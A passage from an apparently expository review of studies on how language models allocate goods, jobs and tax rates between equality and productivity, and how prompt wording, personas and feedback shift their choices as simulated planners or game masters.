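Hosseini and Khanna then offered the models a short menu of finished allocations. GPT-4o and Claude now picked the equal one in more than 80% of attempts at that same problem. Across the menu problems, Gemini picked equal allocations less than 2% of the time, and Llama less than 1%. So GPT-4o and Claude showed a strong preference for equality only when they didn't have to work out the allocation themselves.

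The written explanations suggest that this happened because the models tended to go through the goods one at a time and give each to someone who valued it highly. This quickly produces a high total but works poorly for equality, which depends on everyone's sum at once. The three-person problem has four goods, each of which can go to any of the three people or to nobody. Of the 256 possible allocations, only one gives everyone the same value, apart from the one that gives nobody anything.

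Difficulty isn't the whole explanation. In another problem, giving each of three people the right good produces payoffs of 45, 40 and 45, and giving the five available units of money to the second person makes everyone equal without wasting anything. People found this solution 55% of the time and GPT-4o 8%, while Claude and Llama never did. Telling GPT-4o that it cared about equality raised its rate to 21%, and making equality its explicit objective raised it to 37%. A game master that sets taxes would need to make this kind of transfer.

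Small changes to the prompt also changed the models' choices. Hosseini and Khanna normally let a model answer freely and then had it convert the answer into a fixed data format. When they required the format from the start, the most common allocation changed in three of the ten problems for GPT-4o and in seven for Claude. With the format required, Gemini gave one allocation 99 times out of 100, but only 7 times after they shuffled the order of the goods. Software that runs a simulated world often needs answers in a fixed format, so a preference tested in free text may have different effects in a game master.

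All four models are well over two years old. A current model could easily check 256 allocations, so the search failures have probably disappeared. The preference for high totals may remain, because it also appeared where the equal solution was easy to find.

### Splitting a pot of money

Other experiments give the opposite impression, that models split everything evenly. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, tested ten open-weight models in a version of the dictator game. Player A offers player B a share p of a pot. If B accepts, A keeps the rest, and if B refuses, A keeps everything. A purely selfish player A would offer nothing. Most of the models offered close to half as player A, regardless of the pot's size. Gemma 3 offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered very little.

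Cook and colleagues summarised these choices with a standard formula for inequality aversion:

$$v(p) = (1-p) - \alpha\max(1-2p,\,0) - \beta\max(2p-1,\,0)$$

The first term is the share that A keeps. The number α sets the penalty for ending up with more than B, and β sets the penalty for ending up with less. For offers up to half, the formula simplifies to

$$v(p) = (1-\alpha) + (2\alpha-1)\,p$$

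so the best offer depends entirely on whether α is above 0.5. If it is below, every extra coin for B lowers the score, and A should offer nothing. If it is above, A should offer exactly half. Converted from the logarithms in the paper, α is about 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick and between 1.5 and 3.7 for the eight other models that allowed an estimate. Cook and colleagues put the typical human value at about 0.42.

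If the formula is right, a sentence that raises α from 0.1 to 0.4 leaves the best offer at zero, but one that raises it from 0.4 to 0.6 crosses the tipping point and moves the best offer to half. A sentence that raises α from 2 to 4 again changes nothing. A researcher who tested the same sentence on three models could therefore see a large effect in one and none in the other two, even if the sentence made all three more averse to inequality.

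Some models' choices fell on different sides of the tipping point depending on their role. Llama 4 Scout recommended offering about 1% of the pot when advising player A, but offered about 45% when playing as A. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended about 1% as an adviser. It offered about 16% when the prompt addressed it directly as a player, and about 44% when the prompt described the game in the third person and then asked it to take A's part. An adviser presumably has a duty to its client, which would explain the low recommendations. A game master is neither a player nor one player's adviser, so none of these figures reliably predicts how it would behave.

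Disguising the dictator game also changed the offers. In one version with the same arithmetic, a currency trader decides how large a discount to offer a buyer, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing. After reading the models' reasoning, Cook and colleagues think the disguise works partly because it makes the models draw less on the academic literature about such games. An even split in the undisguised game may therefore partly reflect that literature.

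Assigning personas to the models was less successful. Differences between personas explained about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but less than 6% for any other model. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant called Kathleen, offered 45% and cited the professional value of fairness and balance. The persona gave it new reasons for much the same offer. These personas were demographic profiles, with an age, a job and a home town, so their weak effect does not show that an instruction about equality would fail. It does show that a game master can explain its rulings in terms of its assigned character without changing them.

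Cook and colleagues also changed the model's internal activity directly, rather than through the prompt. They collected pairs of prompts that differed in only a few words, such as "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and "You are a fair and equitable agent", and recorded how the model's internal activity differed between the two. They then added a multiple of that difference to the activity while the model played. Offers moved towards zero or towards half, depending on the direction of the change. At extreme strengths, even Gemma 3 began to offer equal splits. The same method could serve as a check in a simulated town. If changing the activity in the direction of fairness altered who ended up with what and a written instruction did not, the researcher would know that the town could respond and that the instruction was too weak.

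### Generous and selfish recipients

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) used personas that state a social attitude. The model played one of four people sharing ten items. It learned what its own items were worth to it and answered whether it found its share acceptable. Some prompts added "You are a generous person who cares about the well-being of others", and others "You are a selfish person who only cares about their own well-being". The table gives acceptance rates when the model could see only its own items, each based on 60 answers.

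| Model | Share worth at least a quarter: no persona / generous / selfish | Share worth at least half: no persona / generous / selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-14B | 100% / 100% / 3% | 100% / 100% / 90% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 35% / 50% / 27% | 100% / 98% / 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% / 85% / 77% | 100% / 95% / 100% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 87% / 93% / 97% | 57% / 67% / 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% / 82% / 100% | 100% / 37% / 100% |

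The same persona sentence affected the models differently. With the selfish persona, Phi-4 rejected nearly every quarter share, while Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted all of them, as it had without a persona. The generous persona barely changed Phi-4's results in these two columns, but it made Gemini 2.5 Pro refuse most of the shares worth half the treasure or more, which is reasonable for a generous person. Other results are harder to explain, such as selfish Phi-4 rejecting a tenth of those large shares.

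When Gemma-3-27B could see everyone's items, the selfish persona raised its acceptance of envy-free shares from 53% to 78%. A share is envy-free if the recipient would not rather have anyone else's items. A selfish person has no reason to object to such a share, since none of the other three is better, so the persona may have made the model more consistently self-interested. Han and colleagues found no general rise or fall in acceptance under either persona, as one would expect if a preference changes which shares a model objects to. An overall acceptance rate could therefore hide a real effect.

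The test has limited relevance to game masters because accepting a share is a different task from handing shares out. The persona comparison also left out GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model in the study. Without a persona, this model accepted every envy-free share but fewer than 1% of shares that met only one of two weaker standards. People accepted those shares nearly half the time. If models are becoming this decisive by default, an instruction can push them less far in the direction they already favour.

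### Why the default changes with the task

These studies appear to disagree about what models prefer when they aren't assigned a preference. Cook and colleagues mostly found equal splits, while Hosseini and Khanna found high totals and tolerance of inequality. The same lean towards efficiency appears when a model allocates work over many rounds. Much of the disagreement could come from how much of the total a model had to give up for an equal split in each task.

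Suppose an outside planner scores an allocation as the total minus a weight w times the gap between the richest and the poorest. When the planner is only dividing a sum of money, the total is the same for every split, so any positive w makes an equal split best. In the Alice and Bob problem, equality substantially lowers the total, so the best allocation depends on w.

| Weight on the gap | Best payoffs for Alice and Bob |
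|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 80, 40 |
| 0.5 to 1.67 | 45, 65 |
| 1.67 to 3 | 45, 40 |
| Above 3 | 35, 35 |

A planner with the same weight of 0.3 in both choices would divide a pot of coins evenly in one and give Alice twice as much as Bob in the other. So an even split of money is weak evidence that a model would protect equality in an economy where doing so reduces production. The trade-off in a town that builds houses is more like the one between Alice and Bob.

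The currency trader's decision has the same arithmetic as the dictator game but produced different offers, so the formula does not explain everything. Models also respond to the kind of decision they are asked to make. Han and colleagues had another language model classify the written reasoning of three models. When asked whether a share was acceptable, with everyone's items visible, the models most often judged the share against a standard of fairness. When asked whether to swap shares with someone else, they reasoned mostly about their own payoff, unless the allocation was envy-free. Prompting a game master to rule on a trade could introduce a standard in the same way, before the experimenter has added any preference.

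### Separating the instruction from the default

Because the default varies so much, a model's agreement with its instruction is weak evidence that the instruction had any effect. Suppose a game master has to divide ten coins between two agents. It splits them equally in 95 of 100 runs when given no preference, and in 97 of 100 when told that it cares about equality. Its choices match the instruction 97% of the time, but the difference from the default is only two runs in a hundred, which could easily be chance.

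Now suppose the same game master, told to care about productivity, usually gives most of the coins to the more skilled agent and splits them equally in only 20 runs. The rates of equal splits under the two instructions differ by 77 points, but 75 of those points come from the productivity instruction, so the gap alone doesn't show that both instructions work. Measuring the effect of each requires runs with no stated preference, which the town experiment lacked.

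GPT-4o's results in the problem with money show the reverse pattern. Telling the model to care about equality raised its share of equal solutions from 8% to 21%. Hosseini and Khanna found this increase statistically significant, but most of the model's solutions were still unequal.

The choice of baseline also matters, because "no stated preference" can mean several things. Hosseini and Khanna compared their personas with a prompt that asked for the fairest allocation. Telling a model to care about total value produced large increases in high-total allocations relative to that baseline. The increases would have been smaller relative to a prompt that asked only for "an allocation", because the models already leaned toward high totals. A game master's baseline prompt should therefore omit only the preference from the working prompt and keep the role, the output format and any mention of fairness.

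A test of an assigned preference can fail because the model's default already matches the instruction. If every run without an instruction ends in an equal split, an instruction to favor equality cannot make the split more equal, and a null result doesn't show whether the model would follow the instruction if its default were different. Researchers can avoid this by choosing decisions on which the model's choices vary by default, or by giving it an instruction that goes against its default. Gemma 3 suits the second approach because it offered nothing in the ordinary dictator game. If a sentence about equality got it to offer half, the default could not explain the result.

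## A model that hands out work over many rounds

A game master makes many small decisions, and each one changes the situation for the next. A model that would split a single pot of coins evenly might still give a few agents most of the work over a hundred rounds, since no single decision looks unfair. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated town in which a language model plays the mayor and hands out jobs to twelve weaker models. Unlike the models that divided goods between Alice and Bob, the mayor sees an inequality figure after every decision and can adjust later ones.

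### One round in the town

The twelve recipients are open models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. The mayor knows them only by codes such as AAA, and by a table of their scores on five standard tests. The jobs are maths problems and questions that require combining several facts. A round goes as follows:

1. The mayor receives a job, writes out its reasoning and names one recipient.
2. The program looks up whether that recipient solves the job and what its answer costs. The cost is the length of the answer divided by the speed at which the recipient generates text, so large and long-winded models are expensive.
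3. The program adds one to the recipient's job count even if the recipient failed, because the town pays a commission for every attempt.
4. The program recalculates the town's return on investment (ROI), which is total successes divided by total cost, and the Gini coefficient of the twelve job counts.
5. The mayor receives both figures, along with each recipient's job count, success rate, cost and ROI. If the recipient failed, the mayor can give the job to another, up to a fixed number of retries. Otherwise the next job arrives.

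With retries, a sequence of 50 jobs lasts about 100 rounds. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, efficiency is the ROI, and the final score is fairness times efficiency. Efficiency differs from productivity, which is the total that everyone earns. A town that solves a few problems very cheaply can have a higher ROI than one that solves many.

If k of the twelve recipients share all the work equally and the others get none, fairness is k/12. A fairness of 0.25 is therefore equivalent to three recipients sharing all the work equally, and 0.5 is equivalent to six.

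Shi and colleagues designed the job sequences so that equality and efficiency would conflict. If different jobs suited different recipients, giving each job to the right recipient would also spread the work. To prevent this, they recorded which recipients could solve each job, grouped the jobs with similar patterns of success, and built 63 sequences from the groups. Within a sequence, a recipient who is good at the first job tends to be good at the fortieth, so the mayor raises efficiency mainly by returning to the same few recipients.

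Shi and colleagues also computed every recipient's answers in advance, so a recipient who gets plenty of work does not improve, as Dorothy might in Dizaji's town, and one who gets none cannot protest or leave. The final job counts are the sum of the mayor's decisions. This makes the benchmark a reasonable test of compliance over many rounds, but it can't be used to tell whether an instruction's effect would persist if other agents could react. The mayor's prompt includes only the last three turns, so the mayor always has the running totals but loses any plan it wrote earlier.

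### Simple rules against twenty models

Shi and colleagues tested 20 models from 2025 and four rules that need no language model. The fairness-first rule gives each job to whoever has had the fewest and breaks ties in favour of the highest ROI. The efficiency-first rule chooses among the few recipients with the highest ROI so far. A third rule chooses among the top six, and the fourth picks at random. The table shows all four rules and nine of the models.

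| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness-first rule | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.46 |
| Efficiency-first rule | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (best model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.13 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.64 | 47.6 | 28.48 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.45 | 69.5 | 28.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.49 | 68.9 | 27.98 |
| Random assignment | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.63 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.48 | 61.7 | 27.59 |
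| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.53 | 48.2 | 24.20 |
| Grok 4 | 0.62 | 34.9 | 22.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | 46.8 | 18.66 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 17.97 |
| Top-six rule | 0.53 | 34.3 | 17.01 |

(The scores differ slightly from fairness times efficiency, presumably because Shi and colleagues averaged the product over the sequences.)

All 20 models had fairness scores between 0.42 and 0.64, equivalent to five to eight recipients sharing the work. Random assignment outscored 15 of them, though its lead over GPT-4.1 was far too small to be meaningful. The fairness-first and efficiency-first rules outscored every model.

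Part of this comes from the scoring. The mayor's prompt did not state that the score would be fairness times ROI, so a model's failure to maximise that product shouldn't count against it. The ranking also depends on the fairness scale. With twelve recipients, fairness cannot fall below 0.08, even if one recipient gets every job. Rescaling it to start at zero, as Zheng and colleagues did for their equality index, would cut the efficiency-first rule's score to about 22 and put it below most of the models, though the fairness-first rule would still come first.

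Some comparisons do not depend on how the score weighs the two goals. The fairness-first rule beats Grok 4 on both fairness and efficiency. An allocator that tossed a coin before each sequence to choose between the fairness-first and efficiency-first rules would average about 0.60 for fairness and 81 for efficiency, which is better on both than 18 of the 20 models. Only Kimi K2 and Grok 4 were fairer, and both were much less efficient. The rules use only figures that the mayor also receives every round, so the models could have done much better on both goals.

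One reason they did not is that many of them relied more on the recipients' test scores than on their record in the town. The number of jobs Grok 4 gave each recipient had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the recipient's initial test scores but only 0.26 with its eventual ROI. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 0.56 and 0.76. Test scores can be a poor guide to ROI because they ignore cost. In the paper's sample message, the recipient with the second-best test average has failed all three of its jobs and run up about a third of the town's costs. A recipient ranked ninth has solved one of its two jobs cheaply and has by far the best ROI.

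Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong "utilitarian" orientation and sacrifice equality for output. That fits Hunyuan-TurboS and Claude Sonnet 4, which gained substantial output by allocating work unequally. It fits GPT-5 poorly, since GPT-5 was the least fair of the 20 models but barely more efficient than the fairness-first rule. An allocator can also produce inequality by misjudging who is productive. A game master told to care about productivity in a simulated town could make the same mistake, and an observer who looked only at final inequality would take the result for successful steering.

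The sample message also misstates the Gini coefficient as 0.16, when the twelve job counts printed beneath it give 0.22. If the same error occurred in the real runs, a mayor who relied on the summary figure would have believed the town was more equal than it was.

### Orders, rewards and appeals to be fair

The standard prompt already contains a goal, so the leaderboard figures don't show the models' default preferences. It tells the mayor to "allocate work opportunities fairly and efficiently" and to consider the members' capabilities, their performance and the fairness of the overall distribution. It doesn't specify how much efficiency the mayor may give up for fairness. The prompt also includes a worked example in which a member called Mark fails at a job, John Doe solves it, and the mayor gives John Doe the next job as well. Because the example shows success being rewarded, it may have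 led every model to concentrate the work more.

To see whether they could shift the balance, Shi and colleagues added a few sentences to this prompt and reran the five best and five worst models. They tried four additions, named after ideas from the psychology of social influence. The table gives the average change from the standard prompt.

| Addition | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
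| Threat | +0.08 | −6.3 | +1.5 |
| Temptation | +0.08 | −7.3 | +1.4 |
| Identification | +0.03 | −2.7 | +0.6 |
| Internalization | +0.02 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

An increase of 0.08 is about what adding one recipient to an equal split would produce. The ten models' average efficiency was about 54 with the standard prompt, and the threat reduced it by 12% and the temptation by 13%. The fairness gains are slightly understated because the paper seems to list Gini coefficients instead of fairness scores for DeepSeek-V3.1, which makes that model's improvements appear as declines. Correcting this brings the average gain to about 0.09 for both the threat and the temptation.

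The averages hide very different responses.

| Model | Standard: fairness / efficiency | Temptation | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 / 71.8 | 0.63 / 60.6 | 0.70 / 53.2 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.45 / 69.5 | 0.62 / 48.2 | 0.58 / 50.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.64 / 47.6 | 0.78 / 41.4 | 0.76 / 42.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.59 / 53.7 | 0.64 / 57.0 | 0.67 / 52.9 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.41 / 44.3 | 0.56 / 38.3 | 0.50 / 43.5 |
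| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 / 46.8 | 0.44 / 49.4 | 0.49 / 46.9 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Hunyuan-TurboS, which had been sending much of the work to recipients with a high ROI, each lost more than a quarter of their efficiency when they became fairer under the threat. GPT-5 became fairer by 0.09 under the same threat and lost less than one point of efficiency, probably because the recipients it had favoured did not have an especially high ROI. How much efficiency a model loses by following an instruction to be fair therefore depends on how well it was allocating work beforehand, as well as on the economy it runs.

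Even under pressure, no model distributed the work as evenly as random assignment. The highest fairness score in these runs was Kimi K2's 0.78, compared with 0.82 for random assignment and 0.96 for the fairness-first rule. A model could have followed the order to be fair as fully as possible by giving every job to whoever had the fewest so far. The models apparently took the order as a reason to shift the balance somewhat toward fairness, which is sensible because the prompt still included the instruction to be efficient.

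The gains in the overall score are less certain than the gains in fairness. Shi and colleagues give two scores for Claude Sonnet 4 with the standard prompt, 27.98 on the leaderboard and 30.22 in the influence experiment. That 2.2-point gap is larger than the average improvement from any of the four additions. The two fairness figures for the same model differ by only 0.01, so a shift of 0.08 averaged over ten models is harder to attribute to chance.

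The cause of the shift is unclear. Shi and colleagues infer that models respond more to concrete consequences than to moral argument, but the threat and the temptation both begin with a direct order, "You must be fair to ensure the welfare of each member." The threat then adds a warning of dismissal, and the temptation adds a promise that fairness can strengthen the mayor's position. The two weaker additions have neither an order nor a consequence, so either could explain the difference. Shi and colleagues did not test the order alone, and it might have worked just as well.

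The two weaker additions contain arguments for fairness. One presents it as a universally valued principle of justice, and the other presents it as part of the team's culture and promises the mayor acceptance by the team's members. The paper's definitions of identification (wanting to belong) and internalization (holding the value oneself) suggest that the two texts are printed under each other's names. It is unclear whether the results are switched too, but both effects are small, so a switch would change little.

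None of the four is a stated social preference of the kind that Dizaji gave the game master. An order backed by a threat gives the mayor a selfish reason to be fair, while an argument about justice gives it a moral reason that it may or may not accept. Telling the mayor "you care about equality among the members" would make equality one of its own aims. Shi and colleagues did not test that sentence or a matching one about productivity. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that adding text in favour of fairness to a prompt that already mentions it usually moves a long series of decisions in that direction. A simple statement of values could have an effect between the 0.02 of the softer appeals and the 0.09 of the orders, or outside that range.

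### The effect of a shorter answer

Shi and colleagues also tested an instruction unrelated to values, telling the models to explain their choices very briefly or in a single short sentence. They report that models became less fair and more efficient when they wrote less, and interpret this as a utilitarian instinct that longer reflection restrains.

The detailed results support only half of that claim. Their column headings are wrong, but most of the numbers can be matched to the leaderboard. DeepSeek-V3.1's figures are ambiguous, so it is excluded here. Under the one-sentence limit, fairness fell in seven of the other eight models, and the average change across all eight was −0.08. Efficiency rose in four models and fell in four, with an average change of about −1.

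| Model | Length of answer (tokens) | Fairness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 358 → 45 | 0.59 → 0.42 | 53.7 → 54.9 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 430 → 36 | 0.45 → 0.26 | 69.5 → 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 147 → 27 | 0.64 → 0.51 | 47.6 → 58.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,600 → 1,028 | 0.44 → 0.38 | 46.8 → 62.6 |
| o3 | 364 → 365 | 0.43 → 0.40 | 52.1 → 41.4 |

Hunyuan-TurboS distributed work about as unequally as the efficiency-first rule but achieved well under half of that rule's efficiency, because it had narrowed its choice to a few inefficient recipients. A simpler explanation than a utilitarian preference is that a model limited to one sentence defaults to a familiar name. The largest drops in fairness came from models whose answers shrank to a fifth of their length or less. The limit did not shorten o3's output, so its results don't test the effect of writing less.

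A request for brevity lowered fairness by about as much as an instruction to be fair raised it, although the two experiments covered somewhat different sets of models. This is a problem for game masters because designers of simulations often ask for short answers to save money. Also, if the game master happened to write longer explanations in the equality condition than in the productivity condition, the extra length alone could make the outcomes more equal.

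The conference version of the study, *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, July 2026), still covers 20 models. Its abstract keeps the finding about persuasion but no longer mentions output length. No follow-up seems to have run the benchmark on models from 2026.

### One goal at a time

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test of a plain instruction, in a different workplace. A language model manages four workers for 30 periods, and each period it gives each worker one of four tasks of different sizes. Pay depends only on the size of the task, but the company's revenue also depends on the worker's productivity. The best worker brings in 19 times as much as the worst on the same task. Giving the big tasks to the best workers maximises revenue, while equal pay costs the company about 30% of it.

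The prompt contained a single goal, which was "to maximize the company's revenue" in one condition and "to ensure that workers are paid equally" in another. Each model managed the same 18 randomly generated workplaces under both goals. Fish and colleagues computed a competency score by averaging the share of possible revenue achieved under the revenue goal and the share of possible inequality avoided under the equality goal. Of the 16 models, 15 scored at least 0.92 and 14 scored at least 0.95.

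A model could score fairly well while ignoring its instructions. If it always paid everyone equally, it would avoid nearly all inequality and still collect about 70% of the revenue, for an average of 0.85. But a model can't average 0.95 without scoring at least 0.90 on each goal, so these fourteen models must have allocated tasks quite differently under the two goals, and in the stated direction each time. With the same workplaces in both conditions and one sentence changed, this is much stronger evidence of compliance over many rounds than the single runs in Dizaji's town.

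Fish and colleagues had no condition without a goal and did not test other wordings of these goals. The workers, like Shi and colleagues' recipients, cannot react. A sole goal is also easier to follow than a preference that a game master must balance against other duties. When the prompt contained both goals and called them conflicting, every model except Gemini 3 Pro Preview (15 of 16) chose allocations closer to equal pay than to maximum revenue.

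Shi and colleagues describe the opposite, a leaning towards efficiency, even though several models took part in both studies. GPT-4.1 had a fairness of only 0.48 as a mayor, but as a manager it equalised pay almost perfectly. This may be partly because efficiency gains are smaller in the workplace, where moving from equality to maximum efficiency raises revenue by a little over 40%. In the town, switching from the fairness-first to the efficiency-first rule triples the ROI. The workplace also guarantees every worker a task in every period, and its prompt defines the egalitarian goal precisely, as small differences in total pay, while the mayors were given no such definition of "fairly". Managers could also look up all earlier periods and keep notes.

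Some models were inconsistent when they had to balance the two goals. On a scale from 0 (equal pay) to 1 (maximum revenue), Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.19, but every run landed either below 0.4 or above 0.8. It seems to have settled on one goal early in each run and stuck with it, so a single run could have suggested either preference.

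## Tax planners given a welfare goal as a reward, in words or as a yearly score

Taxpayers can react to what a planner does, unlike the workers in the job-allocation experiments, who took whatever the model gave them. A tax planner sets the rates, and everyone else then decides how much to work, trade and save, so a planner can pursue its goal faithfully and still miss it by misjudging those decisions. A game master faces the same difficulty because the agents in its town have their own plans.

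Researchers have given tax planners a goal as the reward that trains a neural network, as a request in a language model's prompt, or as a score shown to the model after every tax year. How close the planner gets to its goal depends heavily on this feedback and on how much time the taxpayers have to adjust. A study from November 2026 comes closest to answering the separate question of whether the words of the goal matter.

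### How one tax changes both equality and work

Zheng and colleagues tax income in brackets, an arrangement that two language-model studies from 2025 copied. Each rate applies only to the part of an agent's income that falls inside its bracket. At the end of the tax year, the program adds up the revenue and pays it back in equal shares. If agent i earns $z_i$ and owes $T(z_i)$, its income after tax is

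$$z_i - T(z_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} T(z_j)$$

An invented town has one builder and three gatherers. The builder earns 20 coins per house, and each gatherer earns 10 coins whatever happens. Building gets more tiring as the year goes on. The builder counts the effort of the first house as a loss of 4 coins, the second as 8, the third as 12 and the fourth as 16, and has no time for a fifth. Without taxes, the builder makes all four.

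Now the planner leaves the first 20 coins of income untaxed and takes half of everything above that. Each further house still brings in 20 coins, but the builder pays 10 of them in tax and gets 2.50 back as a quarter share of the tax revenue. The remaining 12.50 coins are enough to justify a third house but not a fourth. At a rate of 90%, a further house leaves the builder only 6.50 coins, so the builder stops after the first.

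| Rate above 20 coins | Houses built | Total coins | Each gatherer ends with | Equality index | Equality × productivity | The same product if the builder still made four houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 110 | 10 | 0.36 | 40 | 40 |
| 50% | 3 | 90 | 15 | 0.67 | 60 | 70 |
| 90% | 1 | 50 | 10 | 0.80 | 40 | 94 |

Of these three rates, a planner that wanted only productivity would choose 0%, and one that wanted only equality would choose 90%. The gatherers gain nothing from the 90% rate, because the builder no longer earns any income taxed at that rate. A planner that wanted the highest product of equality and productivity should choose 50%. But if it judged the rates before the builder reacted, it would choose 90%, expecting a score of 94 but getting 40.

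### A reward learned over a billion steps

The AI Economist, a system built by Zheng and colleagues, learns to handle such reactions through repeated practice. Four or ten agents live in a small world where they gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses, earning 10 to 30 coins per house depending on their skill. Each agent learns to maximise its own utility, and the planner learns to maximise a welfare score for the whole society. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, from 0% to 100% in five-point steps. It can observe what each agent owns and has earned, but not how skilled the agent is.

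Training the agents and the planner together is unstable because a change in taxes changes the best way for agents to behave, and when the agents adapt, the best taxes change too. Untrained agents also waste most of their effort, so if taxes and the penalty for labour apply in full from the start, they may learn that doing nothing is best.

Zheng and colleagues therefore start without taxes and gradually raise the penalty agents receive for working. They then introduce taxes, initially capped at 10%, and make the planner choose almost at random for a while, so that the agents learn to respond to many different tax systems before the planner starts trying to improve on them. The planner and agents then adapt to each other for most of a billion steps. Even with these precautions, the planner's reward swung widely early in training.

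They compared the result with a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. For people at a given income, it sets the tax rate on the next coin at

$$\tau = \frac{1-G}{1-G+a\,e}$$

G is the value of an extra coin to people above that income, relative to its value to the average person. The number a depends on the shape of the income distribution, and e, the elasticity, measures how strongly earnings react to taxes. With G at 0.3 and a at 2, the tax rate is 29% if the elasticity is 0.87 and 10% if it is 3.

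Those two elasticities come from the four-agent world. A standard regression on the agents' incomes and taxes gave an elasticity of about 0.87, but the formula produced the most welfare when Zheng and colleagues set it to about 3. They attribute much of the mismatch to interactions between agents, which the formula ignores. For example, only the most skilled builder earned enough to reach one of the tax brackets. When the rate in that bracket went up, this builder bought less wood and stone, prices and sales fell, and the two least skilled agents earned less. The invented town above leaves out this effect because its gatherers have a fixed income.

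The agents also learned to reduce their taxes under the trained planner by moving income between years so that more of it fell into lightly taxed brackets. The planner still scored higher than the formula on equality times productivity, even when the formula used its best elasticity. The advantage was 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten, averaged over ten training runs with different random seeds.

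Zheng and colleagues trained the planner to maximize either equality times productivity or a sum of the agents' utilities that gives more weight to the poor. With four agents, the planner arrived at similar taxes under both goals. With ten, the tax schedules differed, and rates were lower overall when the goal was equality times productivity. So changing a planner's goal can leave its policy much the same, even when the goal is the reward used in every update to its network.

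This was a mild change because both goals are compromises. Dizaji's trained planners had the same two goals. Later work with trained planners has mostly continued to use equality times productivity. *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) still rewards its governments for production times one minus the Gini coefficient. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025), which uses the AI Economist's world, one of the compared methods raised equality but lost so much productivity that it scored lower on equality times productivity than the study's own method.

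### A request for the best society

In *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), language models play 50 households and the government that taxes them. Each household has a name, age, city and job. Every month for 120 months, the model playing a household reads its expected wage and savings, current prices and the new tax rates, then decides how willing it is to work and how much of its money to spend. Once a quarter, it reviews its past decisions. The government model adjusts the rates for seven income brackets, starting from the US federal income tax rates. The main experiment used qwen-turbo, a low-cost Alibaba model from September 2024.

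Wang and colleagues describe this government as balancing equality and productivity, but the prompt they print never names either one, or a balance between them, as the goal. It lists everyone's income and wealth, the recent tax rates, and the recent figures for productivity and equality, with a note that a higher equality figure means a more equal society. It then requests the tax rates "that you consider best for society" and adds that the planner has total freedom.

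TaxAgent therefore tests a default preference more than a stated one. The model receives two measures of the society and decides how much weight to give each. By the time of the sample prompt, it had raised the rate in every bracket except the lowest, with the top rate going from 37% to 45%. Nobody had told it to redistribute, although the prominence of the equality figures and the note beside them may have pushed it that way.

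The baselines were the US federal tax with fixed rates, a version of Saez's formula, and a free market without taxes. Wang and colleagues scored each system by equality times productivity. For about 40 months the language model's government did no better than the US tax or the formula, but then it pulled ahead and stayed ahead. Its equality index settled between 0.6 and 0.75, compared with 0.6 to 0.65 under the US tax. Two other models, qwen-max and GPT-4o, also beat the baselines in the long run when they played the government, although GPT-4o's results declined somewhat after month 100.

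The main text of *TaxAgent* defines productivity as households' average wealth, whereas Zheng and colleagues add up incomes. The appendix uses total wealth instead, which ranks the tax systems in the same order when the number of households is fixed. Wealth includes past savings, so a tax system can score well because households spend less, even if they produce no more. It is also unclear what measure of productivity the planner saw. Households in the sample prompt own about $96,000 each on average, but the productivity figures in the same prompt run from about 11 to 15, on a scale that the paper does not explain.

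In *TaxAgent*, the free market had the lowest equality and the lowest productivity. In the AI Economist, the free market always had the highest productivity, because untaxed agents worked more. If *TaxAgent* is right about its own economy, moving from no tax to a redistributive tax raised both measures. A planner whose only goal was productivity would then also have a reason to redistribute, so changing the stated goal from equality to productivity might have little effect on the final distribution. How much the two goals conflict depends on the simulated economy, and researchers need to measure this before they conclude from similar outcomes that a planner ignored its instructions.

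A random draw sets the size of every wage and price adjustment in this economy, and Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs with the same model and settings, so chance could account for much of the gap between the curves. The agreement across three models is some evidence that a language model with these figures in its prompt can outperform fixed tax rates, but it doesn't show which part of the prompt was responsible.

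The same set-up could test a stated preference with only small changes. A researcher could use the printed prompt as the condition with no preference and create two other versions, one with an added sentence about caring for equality and one with an added sentence about caring for productivity. All three versions would have to keep the equality and productivity figures, because seeing an equality figure every month reminds the planner of equality whatever its instructions are.

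### A score after every tax year

In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a specific target and a record of its performance. Their main experiments have 100 workers, whose earning power is drawn from US census data. Each worker has a short biography that includes views on tax. One is a startup founder who feels punished by high taxes, and another is a teacher who wants the wealthy to pay more. Each worker chooses to work between 0 and 100 hours a week. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, plays both the workers and the planner.

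The score is again a sum of utilities weighted towards the poor. At the start of each tax year, the planner can move the rate in each bracket by up to 20 points. Its prompt contains the instruction to maximise the score, the distribution of incomes and utilities, recent welfare scores, and the best tax rates so far with the score they achieved. The model itself does not change during the run, so it learns only through the growing record in its prompt.

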